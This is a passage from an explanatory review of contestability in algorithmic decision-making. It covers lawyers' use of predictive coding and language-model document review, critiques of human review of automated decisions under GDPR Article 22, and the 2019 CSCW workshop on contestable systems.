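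Many interviewees had put themselves forward, or been recommended by colleagues, as leaders in using the technology, but were reluctant to discuss it in depth and suggested that the researchers talk to someone else at the firm. A senior partner summed up the general attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." The training materials did little to change this attitude. About three quarters of the main video from Relativity, the leading supplier, explained how to navigate the screen, and much less covered how the software worked or where it might fail.

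Lurie and Mulligan give three reasons for this lack of curiosity. One is that lawyers had come to see the technical work as another profession's job. Firms hired specialists or relied on the software companies' staff to choose the tools, negotiate search methods with the other side and even testify in court. One specialist had watched people in court debate precision and recall when, in the specialist's opinion, nobody present was competent to. A lawyer who delegates this work also delegates part of the decision about the cut-off, though she remains professionally responsible for that decision.

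Lawyers had little commercial reason to look for weaknesses in the software. Software companies increasingly dealt directly with law firms' corporate clients, some of whom told their lawyers which product to use. Sales material often cited a 2012 study by RAND, a research institute, which found savings of up to 70%. Some firms also wanted to show clients that they had the latest technology. A lawyer who investigated the tool's errors would have been questioning a product her client had chosen and her firm was advertising.

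Legal rules also protected lawyers from the errors they were most likely to notice. Interviewees most wanted to talk about the failure of accidentally releasing a privileged document. Parties usually sign a "claw-back" agreement, which lets them retrieve such a document without giving up the privilege. Interviewees showed little concern about relevant documents that the software had wrongly rejected. Judges seldom pressed them about this, because American courts generally let the side producing the documents choose its own methods. In a 2017 ruling that Lurie and Mulligan quote, a federal judge declined to supervise how a party trained its software unless there was good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to hand over documents known to exist.

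### Access on one side, motive on the other

These findings complicate the case for contestable professional tools. The lawyers had status, money and a legal duty to exercise judgement. They could change the training labels and inspect every prediction, far more than most people can do with software that affects their work. Lurie and Mulligan suggest that this access may have reduced the lawyers' curiosity, because people who control a system's inputs and see its outputs can wrongly believe they understand it.

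Lurie and Mulligan also stress that predictive coding doesn't score the lawyers. Their careers don't depend on its outputs, so they have less reason than a rated worker to study it, challenge it or try to game it. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the novice therapists in the CORE-MI study seemed inclined to accept scores of their own work, although those scores had no consequences. Lawyers did overrule the software in one kind of case. When they reviewed its results, they looked almost only at documents due to go to the other side, to remove any that were privileged or irrelevant.

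So the lawyers checked for errors that could hurt their own clients. In the invented example, they would look for the 2,000 irrelevant documents among the 6,000 returned, but would probably never open most of the other 94,000, which include the 1,000 relevant ones the software missed. Those missed documents might have helped the person on the other side of the lawsuit, but she can't see the labels or the rejected documents. Better controls for the company's lawyers wouldn't help her, because the lawyers would have little reason to use them.

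Opponents did object, sometimes before the software had processed anything. Landow Aviation asked a court to approve predictive coding, in its *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, because lawyers for several other parties had objected to it. The results of predictive coding are harder to challenge than those of a keyword search. An opponent can read a list of keywords and argue that it should include "bonus" or a manager's nickname. Predictive coding generally gives no explanation in terms of the legal issues, as Endo points out, so she needs an expert to question it. Courts developed their early approach in disputes between parties who could afford experts, such as *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, in which each side was a mining company worth more than $25 billion. For an employee with a small discrimination claim, an expert might cost more than she could win.

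Liability might give the producing lawyers a stronger motive. One interviewee worried more about software than about human reviewers, because a senior lawyer could blame a contract lawyer (a temporary reviewer) for a mistake but would have to take the blame for a program's. Lurie and Mulligan treat this worry as an exception. A general duty to understand technology doesn't seem to have been enough either. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Are the Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Use in Legal Practice?*, 27 states had adopted a professional rule on technological competence by March 2017, yet Lurie and Mulligan still reported a lack of interest several years later.

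Their conclusion that the profession adopted these tools "without meaningful evaluation" needs some qualification. Lawyers and computer scientists had tested the general approach together in the government-hosted experiments from 2008 onwards, and the 2009 round used a collection of 569,034 emails. Many lawyers also held back from using the tools for years. A self-described enthusiast for predictive coding complained in the National Law Review (2016) that judges were waiting for lawyers to catch up. But public tests of a method don't show how well one company's product works on one client's files, and a lawyer who avoids a tool hasn't necessarily examined it. The interviews revealed no routine scrutiny of particular results, which contestable design is supposed to encourage.

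The evidence is also limited. Lurie and Mulligan's paper is eight pages long, and they interviewed lawyers without observing them at work. They also did not compare ordinary software with a version designed to invite questions. Lawyers might have shown more interest if the screen had displayed the documents just below the cut-off and asked whether to continue past it. The study shows that access to inputs and outputs was not enough for these users, but it does not show that every other design would have failed.

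### Review by language model

Newer tools replace the labelled examples with written instructions. A lawyer describes in a prompt what counts as relevant, and a large language model labels each document. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested one such product, Relativity's aiR, on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The firm compared aiR with a review in which an older Relativity tool ranked the documents and junior contract lawyers made the final decisions. A more expert lawyer independently judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. aiR had caught 64 of them (88% recall) and the older process 47 (64%). The older process had higher precision, at 39% against 29%.

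Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. Contract lawyers could reject documents the older tool found, but nobody filtered the language model's choices. With the same filter on both, recall was 64% for the older tool and about 60% for the language model. Without the filter, the older tool's recall was 97%, but that figure counts all 34,409 documents that reviewers had worked through in the order the tool suggested, and handing over that many would rarely be sensible.

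People disagreed so much about relevance that any recall figure depends on whose judgement it uses. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had accepted. A lawyer who disputes the software's label may therefore be in much the same position as a therapist who disputes a "reflection", because trained people would disagree in both cases.

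Cormack and Grossman treat the choice between recall and precision as a question of proportionality, and they find the language model less useful for making that choice than older tools. The model offered only two workable cut-offs and "no principled way to choose between them". An older type of system, which they had developed themselves, performed about as well after training on 2,000 labelled documents. It also estimated how many relevant documents each possible cut-off would find, so a lawyer could see roughly what she would gain by reviewing more documents. The comparison calls for some caution because they have an interest in the older system and the data come from a single case, but a tool with only two workable cut-offs clearly gives a lawyer less control.

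Prompts could also make challenges easier because lawyers can read them. A lawyer can notice that a prompt's definition of relevance leaves out text messages or a particular subsidiary, whereas she would struggle to find the same gap in a model trained on thousands of labels. An opponent could notice the omission too if she were allowed to see the prompt, but Redgrave kept its prompts confidential. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling that supports some disclosure. The judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team used to select documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions, and the rules require parties to disclose that basis. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

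Several other rulings in 2026 dealt with confidentiality. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court barred parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless a contract prevents the provider from training on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*). On 2 December, a Kansas court ruled against a man representing himself in a trademark dispute with Airbnb. He had given an AI agent access to the company's confidential files without first certifying the required safeguards in writing (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Such rulings help keep documents confidential, but they don't help anyone check whether the software sorted them correctly.

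Lawyers' own duties are becoming more specific. California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect in January 2027, covers the verification and correction of AI outputs (Arnold & Porter, *California's New AI Law*, 2026). But the financial pressure that Kluttz and Mulligan found in 2019 remains. Of the 47 responses to Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 23 gave per-document prices for both language-model review and on-site review by lawyers, and 18 of those put the language model in a lower price band. Every hour a lawyer spends checking the rejected documents reduces that saving.

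The most important recent decision for parties receiving documents in a lawsuit may be *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a federal court in California issued on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn planned to use aiR, and the plaintiffs asked for its error rates, estimates of what it would miss and details of how people would check it. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reports that the court rejected all their challenges and treated the language model as another form of technology-assisted review. A party can demand such details only after identifying a specific deficiency in what it has received, which may be impossible without the figures.

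The court also let LinkedIn use search terms to remove documents before running the language model. The plaintiffs hadn't disputed the terms themselves, but a tool's recall measured after this kind of filtering can be higher than the recall of the whole search. If search terms had already removed 1,000 of the 5,000 relevant documents in the invented example, a model that found 90% of the rest would return 3,600, or 72% of the total.

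WilmerHale, a law firm that welcomed the decision, advises parties who want such figures to negotiate for them before discovery begins. That is practical for a company with its own e-discovery specialists, but an employee with a small claim would have to know which figures to ask for and would have little to offer in exchange.

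## Why was human review of machine decisions thought insufficient?

The lawyers who checked the results of predictive coding were humans in the loop, and they mostly caught the errors that could hurt their own clients. Institutions often offer a similar safeguard to people subject to automated decisions, but critics have given six reasons why it may not protect them. Reviewers tend to defer to the machine, and they take the blame for results they hardly control. They lack facts that only the affected person knows. They see cases one at a time and so miss patterns. They get involved after the developers have made the important choices, and they can decide without hearing from the affected person.

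The explicit case against relying on human intervention came largely from two legal scholars interpreting European data protection law, Marco Almada in 2019 and Claudio Sarra in 2020. No text from 2017 to 2019 makes the whole argument. The HCI researchers mainly criticised transparency and explanation, and Kluttz and colleagues even list compatibility with rules meant to keep humans in the loop as an advantage of contestable design.

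### Reviewers who defer

Automation bias can take the form of an error of commission or an error of omission. A supervisor makes an error of commission if she hears a good counselling session but follows the software's wrong advice and confirms its low score. She makes an error of omission if she never plays a recording because the software gave it a high score, and so misses a counsellor lecturing a client.

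Kluttz and colleagues feared that professionals would defer in this way, but also that they would rely too little on a good tool.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, gives a reason for deference that has little to do with psychology. If the software usually outperforms people, a reviewer who confirms its decision has nothing to explain, but one who changes it must tell her employer why a normally reliable system failed this time. Sarra therefore expects her always to confirm. She may privately think the machine is wrong, so training her to be more sceptical would not help much while she still had to justify overruling it.

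The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

It is less certain how common automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays small sums for quick tasks, and asked them to make judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker signs of the bias, or none.

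*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from a decision-support system and could then change their answer. Neither group's rate of automation bias exceeded 9%. But the experiment counted only people who switched to follow wrong advice, so it did not measure a tired supervisor's most likely failure, which is not looking at all.

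### Blame without control

A human reviewer may be held responsible for a machine's decision despite having little influence over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks and managers had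 chosen not to shut down the reactor.

The other main case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. The pilots responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot has worked properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so any failure after that officially counts as the pilot's.

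The counsellor's clinic could reason similarly. If the software only recommends and the supervisor decides, then an unfair order to retrain is by definition the supervisor's mistake. The clinic can reprimand her and leave the software unchanged, which doesn't help the next counsellor who gets a wrong score.

This goes further than Elish's evidence. The operators she studied had minutes or hours to deal with an emergency, whereas a supervisor could take a week to review a personnel file. Elish also says that moral crumple zones don't arise in every automated system. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. She writes about how the American public assigns blame, not about legal liability.

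Elish first posted the paper in April 2016, and Kluttz and colleagues cite that year's version to support their warning that professionals would take the blame for software's failures. They treat this risk as a reason to give the human more control, not to abandon human review.

### What a reviewer cannot see

A human reviewer can improve on a machine by using information that the machine lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk-assessment software, express this in simple notation:

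machine's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the information in the record, such as a defendant's age and earlier convictions. U is information the judge can observe but the record lacks, such as remorse. The last term, ε, is noise, which includes the judge's fatigue and irrelevant impressions of the defendant's manner. Adding a human therefore adds both useful information and new sources of error.

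The notation has no separate term for what only the affected person knows, called V here. In the 2017 paper's example of a drunk patient, V includes the therapist's reason for asking short, closed questions. A supervisor who reads the report and checks every label still has only X and perhaps some of U. The file contains no sign that V exists, so she has to ask the therapist. Sarra makes the same point in legal terms, observing that a properly argued objection adds new information about the person's case.

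Even a reviewer who did ask would see only one case at a time. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 12% of applicants who have taken parental leave and 8% of everyone else. An employee who reviews 25 applications from such parents should expect three errors instead of the two expected at the usual rate. She could not notice the difference. Across 5,000 such applications, there would be 600 errors instead of 400, and anyone who had the correct answers and compared the totals would see the difference.

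Individual appeals have the same blind spot, so it is a stronger argument for the monitoring that Hirsch and colleagues recommended in 2017 than for contestation.

Human review can also come too late to fix a problem in a system's design. The imaginary bank, for example, counts parental leave as a career break and refuses anyone with a break. A conscientious reviewer would find the break in the applicant's record, apply the rule and confirm the refusal without making a mistake. Only the people who defined "continuously employed", perhaps two years earlier, could have prevented the result. This objection is central to Almada's account of contestability.

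### What Article 22(3) promises

Almada and Sarra both started from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that some call it "the Kafka provision" and gives fully automated recruitment as an example of what it covers.

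The second paragraph allows such decisions in three situations: when a contract requires one, when European or national law authorises it, or when the person consents. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) then requires the organisation to protect the person with at least three rights:

- to obtain human intervention
- to express her point of view
- to contest the decision

The Article lists human intervention and contesting separately, which might suggest that they differ, but it doesn't explain how. Freiesleben and colleagues quote an earlier description of the right to contest as "barely articulated". *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives an example of how little an organisation might have to do. In the example, a company has used software to set the terms of Jane's insurance, and it can satisfy her interests by providing a telephone line on which she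 can ask a human to reconsider.

The word "solely" causes more trouble, because decisions like the clinic's, where a person has the final say, may fall outside the Article. An organisation could then avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in February 2018 with guidance which, in Sarra's summary, says that a decision still counts as fully automated if the reviewer has no real authority to assess and change the result. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the European Court of Justice added in 2023 that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring.

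Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act has the same weakness. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the Act now permits many fully automated decisions by default if the organisation provides safeguards. Like the GDPR, it lists human intervention and contesting the decision as separate safeguards, alongside information and a chance to make representations. The safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement". Critics have objected that this encourages organisations to add token human involvement.

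### Almada's contestability by design

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada identified uncertainty about the scope of the right to human intervention, as well as practical problems with it. The right might cover only decisions made without any human involvement, or every decision that software effectively shapes. In practice, people may lack the information they need to use the right, and the human who intervenes may bring their own biases and limitations.

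He concluded that people would be properly protected only if the means of contesting a decision were a requirement at every stage of a system's life, starting with design. This is what he meant by "contestability by design". Lyons and colleagues describe some of the practical proposals. Developers would involve a representative sample of the people concerned in the design, which should expose risks early and leave less to contest later. They would also tell people about each decision and how to dispute it, for instance through the system's interface.

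At the imaginary bank, a parent in the design group might have asked, before the software refused anyone, what counted as a career break. Changing the definition once would then have spared every later applicant an appeal. But the method depends on including the right people, and a small group will not foresee everything. A model that learns from data may also behave in ways nobody could have discussed in advance.

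In a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, Almada treated access to human intervention as the "bare minimum", but he complained that the law added the human at the end and left too much to chance. His references include the 2017 HCI paper by Hirsch and colleagues, which is direct evidence that an idea from a tool for scoring therapists had reached legal scholarship within two years.

### Sarra's demand for an exchange

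Sarra accepted contestability by design but thought Almada had tied it too closely to human intervention. He argued from the structure of the Article that the right to contest must give a person more than human intervention and a chance to state her opinion, the other two rights on the list. If it merely repeated them, the legislators would have had no reason to include it. It also cannot just be a right to complain that a machine decided, because it applies where the law permits full automation.

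To find out what, Sarra went back to Roman law. *Litis contestatio* was the moment in a lawsuit when the parties called on witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute, which a judge would then decide. In this sense, to contest a decision is to open a procedure. Sarra derived three requirements:

- **A right to be heard**, with a real exchange of arguments. This stops contestation from shrinking to a human's second look.
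- **A right to offer evidence**, which makes an objection more than an opinion.
- **An impartial decision** that considers both sides' claims and not only the efficiency of the automated process.

He concluded that a human in the loop may be of little help unless the parties engage in "a full dialectical exchange", by which he meant that each side gives reasons and answers the other's. If a qualified employee checks that the system worked correctly and confirms the result without speaking to the affected person, the company has provided human intervention but has not dealt with a contestation.

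The exchange also determines what the company must explain. Sarra distinguished "how" a system reached a result from "why" the result is justified. A list of a neural network's weights shows only how the system reached its result. The refused parent wants to know why leave counts as a break, and only someone who can answer for the bank's policy can tell her. Sarra therefore rejected any standard form of explanation and held that the balance of technical description and justification should depend on the dispute.

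Two paradoxes complicate his reading. First, if a human intervenes, the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated, so Article 22 stops applying and the right to contest disappears. A company could exploit this by telling a manager to confirm every decision. Second, if a company used another automated system to handle objections, its response would be a new automated decision to contest, and this would repeat until someone asked for a human.

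For the first paradox, Sarra proposed separating confirmation from change. If the human only confirms the result, the machine has still determined it and the person can still contest it. If the human changes it, the new decision is no longer fully automated. Under this proposal, a manager who approves everything would not remove the right to contest. But it would not help an applicant who asked for €20,000, was refused by the software and was then offered €2,000 by a reviewer, because the reviewer's change might end her right to contest.

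He also doubted that software could properly handle an objection specific to one person, since it works by statistical generalisation. Language models can now respond to individual arguments in ways the systems of 2020 could not, which weakens this part of his case. His demand for an impartial decision still stands, because a company's model could discuss the case at length and still favour the company.

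Sarra's account is a demanding interpretation of the law, as he acknowledged. Its strength is that it applies even when reviewers are careful. If the supervisor at the clinic reached the right answer every time, the counsellor would still have had no part in reaching it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on human oversight, which usually focuses on the person operating the system. The paper examines whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

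### Counting the errors

Routine review and contestation could affect errors differently, as an invented example shows. Software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 800 are wrong. Under routine review, a reviewer looks at every decision and reverses 10% of the wrong ones (80) and 1% of the right ones (92). Under contestation, nobody reviews decisions routinely, but anyone can object. Of the 800 people wronged, 300 object and 180 succeed.

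| | Routine review | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person examines | 10,000 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions put right | 80 | 180 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 92 | 0 |
| Errors left | 800 − 80 + 92 = 812 | 800 − 180 = 620 |

The reviewer leaves slightly more errors than she found. She is far more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, but so many decisions (9,200) were right that her mistaken reversals outnumber her corrections. By the condition given earlier for doctors who overrule a tool, a reviewer who corrects 10% of the errors here reduces the total only if she reverses fewer than 0.87% of the right decisions.

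On these figures, objections work better, but most of the errors still go uncorrected. Of those 620 errors, the people affected challenged 120 without success, and nobody challenged the other 500.

The comparison depends on several assumptions, including that all 800 errors harm the person affected. People don't contest errors in their favour, so if half the errors were undeserved approvals, only 400 people would have a reason to object. At the same rates, 150 would object and 90 would succeed, leaving 710 errors. A bank that lends to people who can't repay, or a court that releases someone dangerous, can't rely on the beneficiaries to report the mistake.

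The example also assumes that nobody overturns a correct decision. If another 200 people object without good grounds and a tenth of them win, that adds 20 errors and brings the total to 640. It also raises the number of objections to 500, and each probably takes longer than a glance at a screen.

The most important assumption is that the reviewer is poor. If she reversed 272 of the 800 wrong decisions (34%) and still wrongly reversed 1% of the right ones, 620 errors would remain, the same number as with objections. An institution could also use both. If objections then removed errors at the same rate as before (180 in 800), they would remove about 140 more and leave about 480. Whether review is worth having therefore depends on how good the reviewers are.

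### Reviewers who catch mistakes

Some field evidence is more favorable to human review than critics might have expected. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was a wrong estimate of the risk. They departed from it even when that required a supervisor's approval, a burden that Sarra, in his 2020 article, thought would make reviewers give in.

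Lee and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Cheng and colleagues studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% when workers used their judgement, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. At Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that academic advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two thirds of their interventions. Professionals like these have access to some of U, the information the record leaves out.

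Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment during the 2021–2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models used the same kinds of information and were about equally accurate, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly selected which model's score the admissions officers saw.

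A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely, so the officers were evidently not deferring to it. But the experiment didn't test whether they caught errors, since admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer. The officers also read each application themselves and used the score as a rough guide. Deference may be more likely from a supervisor who only has to approve a finished decision.

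Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk-assessment software, and that it has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found little evidence on when these overrides make decisions better or worse.

Some human interventions clearly make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that used risk scores to set a default recommendation on bail. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In another study they cite, Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention was most needed.

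The general claim that reviewers defer is therefore too strong. Some professionals with time, experience and their own sources of information resist bad scores. Others defer, or overrule good advice for bad reasons. An institution can't tell from a signature which kind of reviewer it has. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and argues for continuous, rigorous checks on whether human control works. Without them, human oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

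### Does contestation end in human review?

An obvious objection to the argument is that somebody has to decide whether a challenge succeeds, and if that person is an employee using the same software, contestation is still human review. Almada's bare minimum amounts to a way of reaching a human. A number of respondents to the Australian government's 2019 proposal also wanted a person to review contested decisions. An article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit warned that such reviews could be far too much work for a team of people.

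The objection is partly right, because a challenge does not remove the reviewer's biases or make her independent of her employer. Overruling the software could damage her career whether or not anyone has complained. Sarra's demand for an impartial decision may therefore matter more than his demand for a dialogue.

Reviewing a challenged decision differs from routine review. In the invented example, 8% of the decisions a routine reviewer sees are wrong, so she can approve almost everything and nearly always be right. But 300 of the 500 contested decisions, or 60%, are wrong, and a reviewer who knows this has good reason to doubt the machine. She also receives an argument against the result and facts that were not in the file, and the person who objected will notice if she confirms the result without thinking.

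These advantages exist only in cases that somebody raises, whereas routine review, despite its faults, also covers people who would never have complained. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey in which Myers West asked 519 social media users about their experience of having content moderated. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer.

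## What did the 2019 CSCW workshop add, and who was to do the challenging?

Hirsch, Mulligan and Kluttz wanted professionals to question software while they worked with it. Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios, at the University of Illinois, were more concerned with people who want to appeal an algorithm's decisions about them. In November 2019 the five held a workshop in Austin that treated both aims as forms of contestability. They made a wider case for contestability than anyone had before, but left open whether the challenger was mainly the professional using the software or the person the decision was about.

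### Appeals against algorithms

Vaccaro's CV lists the 2017 paper, *Algorithmic Appeals*, as a contribution to a National Science Foundation workshop on trustworthy algorithmic decision making. She and Karahalios examined three settings where people can already ask for a review: the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims. According to Lyons and colleagues, the pair wanted to learn how each setting lets people contest decisions and what difficulties people would probably face when appealing an algorithm's decision. Vaccaro and Karahalios argued that a person needs a system that supports her appeal as well as an understanding of the decision.

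The three settings offer quite different models. A court has a judge who works for neither side, whereas an insurer usually hears the first complaint about its own decision. In credit scoring, American law lets a borrower dispute the facts in her file, but correcting them doesn't change the scoring formula. A designer who copied this dispute process would help people whose records are wrong, but not the parent at the imaginary bank, whose record is accurate and who objects to the rule on career breaks.

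### The Berkeley workshop of June 2018

Mulligan and Kluttz held an earlier workshop at Berkeley on 15 June 2018, with their colleague Jenna Burrell and two organisers from Google, which helped fund it. Its theme was "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?"

*Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) describes a panel that compared human and automated decisions and discussed professionals who already resisted their tools. It draws on interviews by the sociologist Angèle Christin. A senior judge who ignored risk scores explained to her that "There are things you can't quantify". Probation officers adjusted the criteria until the software gave a score they thought right for the defendant. Legal professionals also asked why they should follow a private company's opaque model rather than their own judgement. Yet there were few guidelines on when to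 mistrust such systems or how to contest them.

Another panel started from the people affected by algorithmic decisions. One of its examples was Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose health benefits fell sharply under a new allocation algorithm that had no built-in appeal process. Burrell, who wrote up the discussion, recommended a way to request human review, especially where people can't opt out of a system. She thought "flag" buttons were too limited, because they usually restrict people to a preset list of complaints and may have no lasting effect on how a platform works. She also criticized the word "user", because it doesn't cover everyone a system affects. Court officials use risk software to score defendants, so even if the software had a flag button, a defendant would have to get an official to press it.

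Neither panel's write-up contains the word "contestability", but together they cover both kinds of challenger. Seven months later, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan posted their text on contestability, which focused on the professionals.

### One workshop, two descriptions

The Austin workshop, held on Saturday 9 November 2019, was one of 16 in the conference programme, CSCW's *Workshops* (2019). The organisers described it there in rather different terms than in their published abstract.

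| | Conference programme | Published abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Whether systems are trustworthy and users will engage with them | Which values systems contain and whether decision subjects see them as legitimate |
| Possible challengers | Lay users, experts, regulators and others | Users and decision subjects |
| Obstacles | Opaque design, intellectual property, and the need to explain decisions and protect human rights | Opaque design, intellectual property and gaming |
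| Hoped-for result | A set of questions, and principles for answering them | A taxonomy of contestable systems and an understanding of their value |

People can trust a system without thinking its use is legitimate. A defendant might believe that a risk score is accurate and still think it wrong for a judge to rely on it. An organisation that wants people to adopt its software cares most about their willingness to engage with it, whereas legitimacy matters to people who had no choice about the software.

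The programme's own example fits the abstract better. It concerns software that predicts whether someone will reoffend, and whose predictions cannot be appealed in court. The defendant is not a user, so the software can affect her sentence without her engaging with it. Both texts summarise the same event, and the difference between them is too slight to show that the organisers had changed their minds, though it does show that they were addressing more than one audience.

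They intended to discuss "goals, audiences, and designs", which would be a reasonable basis for a taxonomy, since a doctor's screen and a prisoner's right of appeal differ in all three. They hoped to develop a taxonomy, but the abstract does not contain one.

### What contestability was supposed to achieve

In their abstract, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that contestability can help reveal a system's values, fit its design and use to their context, and build legitimacy.

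The imaginary bank illustrates the first benefit, because the parent's objection reveals that somebody chose to treat parental leave as a sign of risk.

The Berkeley report illustrates the second benefit with a real example, Amazon's face-matching software Rekognition. At its default confidence threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon recommended at least 99% for many police uses on page 131 of a 433-page manual, but in a guest post on Amazon's own site, an analyst at a sheriff's office advised police to use 85%. If suspects could ask which threshold the police had used, and why, the police would have a reason to choose it more carefully.

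Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to assess. According to Alfrink, Keller and colleagues' *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), the workshop paper treats contestability as a form of procedural justice. It gives decision subjects a voice, which makes decisions seem fairer, particularly to people with little power. But decisions can seem fairer without being better. A clinic might make its counsellors feel heard with a comment box that never changes a score. Vaccaro and Karahalios had reason to be alert to this, because the year before they had published *The Illusion of Control*, a paper on the placebo effects of control settings.

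Alfrink and colleagues also attribute the phrase "deep system property" to the workshop paper, though it does not appear in the published abstract. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) repeats the attribution, but it has the same lead author, so it is not independent confirmation. Alfrink and colleagues explain the phrase as referring to people and machines making decisions jointly. On that reading, developers would have to build contestability into how a system reaches its results, and adding a complaints form to a finished product would not be enough.

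Part of this idea came from mixed-initiative interaction, the approach Horvitz had applied to his calendar assistant. Alfrink and colleagues describe a decision as the outcome of a "negotiation" between system and user, and credit this partly to a 1997 paper by Novick and Sutton that the workshop text cites. The link to that earlier research is therefore documented by 2019, whereas the chapter by Kluttz and colleagues only resembled it. A doctor who corrects a risk classifier can fairly be said to decide jointly with it, but a defendant takes no part in the decision until someone lets her object.

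### Opacity, trade secrets and gaming

The abstract lists several obstacles. The technical one is that a contestable system has to show its values accurately, expose its decisions meaningfully to users, and let them influence how it performs. This is harder if its developers designed it to be opaque.

Intellectual property was the obstacle for the Houston teachers. The system that scored them, EVAAS (Education Value-Added Assessment System), predicts pupils' academic growth. Value-added methods compare pupils' results with what a statistical model expected of them. In a much simplified form, a teacher's score is

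v = average actual result − average predicted result.

If a class was predicted to average 62 points but averaged 58, the teacher's score is −4. She can check the 58 against her pupils' test papers, but she can't check the 62 without knowing which earlier results the model used and how. If the model had the wrong class list and the prediction should have been 57, her score should have been +1.

As Lyons and colleagues describe the 2017 case, the teachers' successful argument was about this lack of information. They did not have to prove any particular score wrong, which would have been difficult without access to the company's methods.

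Gaming a system means changing the things it measures to get a better result without deserving it. A counsellor who learned that reflections raised her score might repeat her client's words all session. Institutions often give gaming as a reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents honest challenges.

Burrell and colleagues suggest that companies should reconsider how much they need to hide. Some of the data used in decisions is hard to game, and Wikipedia operates very openly. When American lenders explain why they refused credit, applicants can change how they manage their money and qualify later. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether the applicant has become a better risk or only looks like one. They also point out that users can express their autonomy through gaming. Someone with no way to object to a rule may try to get around it, so a working appeal process could remove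 one motive for gaming.

### Google's fact-check panels

In *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems*, Emma Lurie, who later worked with Mulligan on a study of lawyers, applied the idea to a system that several groups might challenge. She addressed "the contestability community". The paper is dated October 2019, a month before the workshop, but does not list where she presented it.

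Lurie compares the objectives that Hirsch and colleagues set out in 2017 with the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network. Both include openness about methods and a way to correct mistakes. She then considers two tasks that developers were trying to automate.

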